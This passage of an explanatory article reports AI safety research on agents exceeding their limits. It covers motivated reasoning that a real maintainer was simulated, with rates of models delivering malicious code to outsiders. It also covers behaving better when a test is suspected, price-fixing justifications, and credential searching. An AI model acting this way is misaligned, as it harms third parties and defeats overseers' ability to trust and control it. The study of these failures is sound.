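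Another possibility is that Mythos 5 sincerely believed the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues list 15 bad arguments that models, when asked, gave for believing this. In about a third of its answers, Mythos 5 argued that the exercise must have a solution, so the only route it had found must be part of the exercise. In 12%, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign that its surroundings were fake, although Anthropic had deployed the model in June 2026.

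Some of these may be simple errors. A model that learned about the world from older text might well find the date suspicious. The researchers suspect something closer to motivated reasoning, partly because every bad argument they found supported the conclusion that let the model carry on. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the maintainer was real, so a model that reached the right answer had good arguments available and didn't need bad ones. The stronger evidence is that Mythos 5 became more inclined to call the maintainer simulated as it continued the task, without any new evidence, and that it used bad arguments more often than less capable models from the same company did.

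Like Mythos 5, five of the six other models in the main comparison often continued the attack in situations where, if asked, they said it would harm real people. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between what models said and what they did in only three: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

### Do newer models show more restraint?

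Because a replay of one incident might exaggerate a rare fault, Järviniemi and colleagues also used 100 invented scenarios to test how far eight models would go against outsiders. Each gave the model a hacking exercise with a stated target and a record of failed attempts to reach it. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the main reason the models gave in their reasoning for not doing so.

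| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
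| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same perfect score, but GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it predicted that it would fail, which does not show a sense of proportion. Opus 4.8 may also look better than it is, because its reasoning was so long that it ran out of room in 153 of its 200 runs.

Greater ability could easily lead to more attacks among models that stopped mainly because of obstacles. That may partly explain why Mythos 5 attacked more than Opus 4.8, and why GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra attacked more than GPT-5.5. Yet the Claude models after Mythos 5 attacked far less, and usually gave the right sort of reason. Restraint has risen with ability in some releases and fallen as ability rose in others, much as one would expect if it depended on how developers trained each model.

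The improvement may not be entirely real. The newer Claude models were much more likely to suspect that the exercise was a test of their alignment, and a model that suspects this has a reason to behave well that it may not have in ordinary use. Mythos 5 raised the possibility in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the lower rates to better alignment.

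GPT-6 Astra poses the opposite difficulty, because its 32% could overstate what it would do on a real network. In 89% of its runs it correctly stated that the results it was getting were fabricated, so it may have attacked because it thought nobody could get hurt. Even so, it was attacking people outside its assigned target, and believing that a situation is unreal is not a very safe excuse. Järviniemi and colleagues mention that OpenAI found models reasoning that they were in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal traffic, which was real work.

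Anthropic ran its own comparison in September, using an exercise that had no solution within the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The latter two almost never attacked in AISI's 100 scenarios, so the size of the improvement depends on the test. An exercise with no permitted solution is a hard, and possibly more useful, test of whether a model will accept failure. But the two newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated.

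The same two models also did worse in AISI's replays than in its invented scenarios. In the replays, they took over from Mythos 5 when an attack was already under way, whereas in the scenarios they had to start one. This may be another case of the inherited drift in the hedge fund experiment. Perhaps the warehouse company should worry more that a new agent would keep armed guards hired by its predecessor than that it would hire them itself.

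AI systems also overreach in ways other than hacking. Anthropic recalls that in a simulated business, Claude Fable 5 found justifications for fixing prices with its competitors, a practice it had earlier called unethical. Another model, Claude Mythos Preview, had searched a computer's running programs for users' login details. Both cases resemble reward hacking. Anthropic had described milder faults of this kind before it released Mythos 5, but its pre-release tests gave no warning of anything so severe.

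In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. The reports don't make clear whether it misread its limits or ignored them. The case counts against the hope that each new model will have more judgement than the last, but it supports Pinker's expectation that engineers will test a product and hold it back if it fails.

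### Steady pursuit of a wrong goal, or a hot mess?

The paperclip maximiser fails in the same way every time because it always pursues the same goal, whereas people more often fail by being disorganised. Hägele and colleagues tried to measure which kind of failure is more typical of language models.

They divide a model's error into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results scatter around their average. The researchers call the share of the error that comes from variance the model's incoherence. Suppose the company wants 1,000 boxes and gives an agent the same order many times.

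| What the agent orders | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1,200 | 1,200 | 40,000 | 0 | 40,000 | 0 |
| 800 half the time, 1,200 half the time | 1,000 | 0 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 1 |
| 1,000 half the time, 1,200 half the time | 1,100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 0.5 |

The agent that always orders 1,200 behaves as if it had a goal of its own. The one that swings between 800 and 1,200 makes errors just as large but doesn't consistently pursue a different goal.

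Hägele and colleagues adapted this method to each task and used it on Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. In every setting, incoherence rose as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. When they asked Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, for example, it gave a different response almost every time.

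Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their errors were more consistent than those of smaller models on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest ones, though that last trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As network size increased, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that the networks learned the goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

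If powerful systems fail like this, Hägele and colleagues expect the failures to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The warehouse agent might make unrelated mistakes, such as flooding the car park one day and cancelling the insurance the next, but it wouldn't spend years secretly buying paperclip factories.

That is somewhat reassuring, but less than it seems, because incoherence is a proportion and can rise as a system gets better. An agent that orders 950 boxes half the time and 1,050 the other half has an incoherence of 1, yet it comes much closer to what the company wants than one that always orders 1,200. A system could likewise become more incoherent on this measure while getting better at carrying out a long plan. The models in the experiments were also much less capable than those of late 2026.

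The two kinds of failure can occur in the same system. An agent may fall into one excess or another unpredictably, then pursue it steadily. In AISI's original tests, Mythos 5 overstepped its limits in nine of 43 runs, so chance seems to have played some part in whether it started. Once the attack was under way, it carried on in every replay with all 16 statements about the maintainer in place. Similarly, the small models in *BioBlue* could behave well for dozens of steps, but they rarely recovered once they had started to run away.

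Hägele and colleagues believe that their own tasks rewarded what people wanted, but they worry that where training rewards something slightly different, bias will come to dominate as models improve, because a more capable model will learn the wrong target more exactly. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that this happened with Mythos 5. If its training rewarded finishing the task, the training may have favoured reasoning that reached whatever conclusion allowed the model to finish.

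Their evidence for this is indirect, because they knew little about how Anthropic had trained the model. Anthropic investigated and found no single cause. Biased reasoning appeared in some of its reinforcement learning runs but didn't become more common as training went on, which is some evidence against the idea that the rewards were reinforcing it. Additional alignment training made it rarer.
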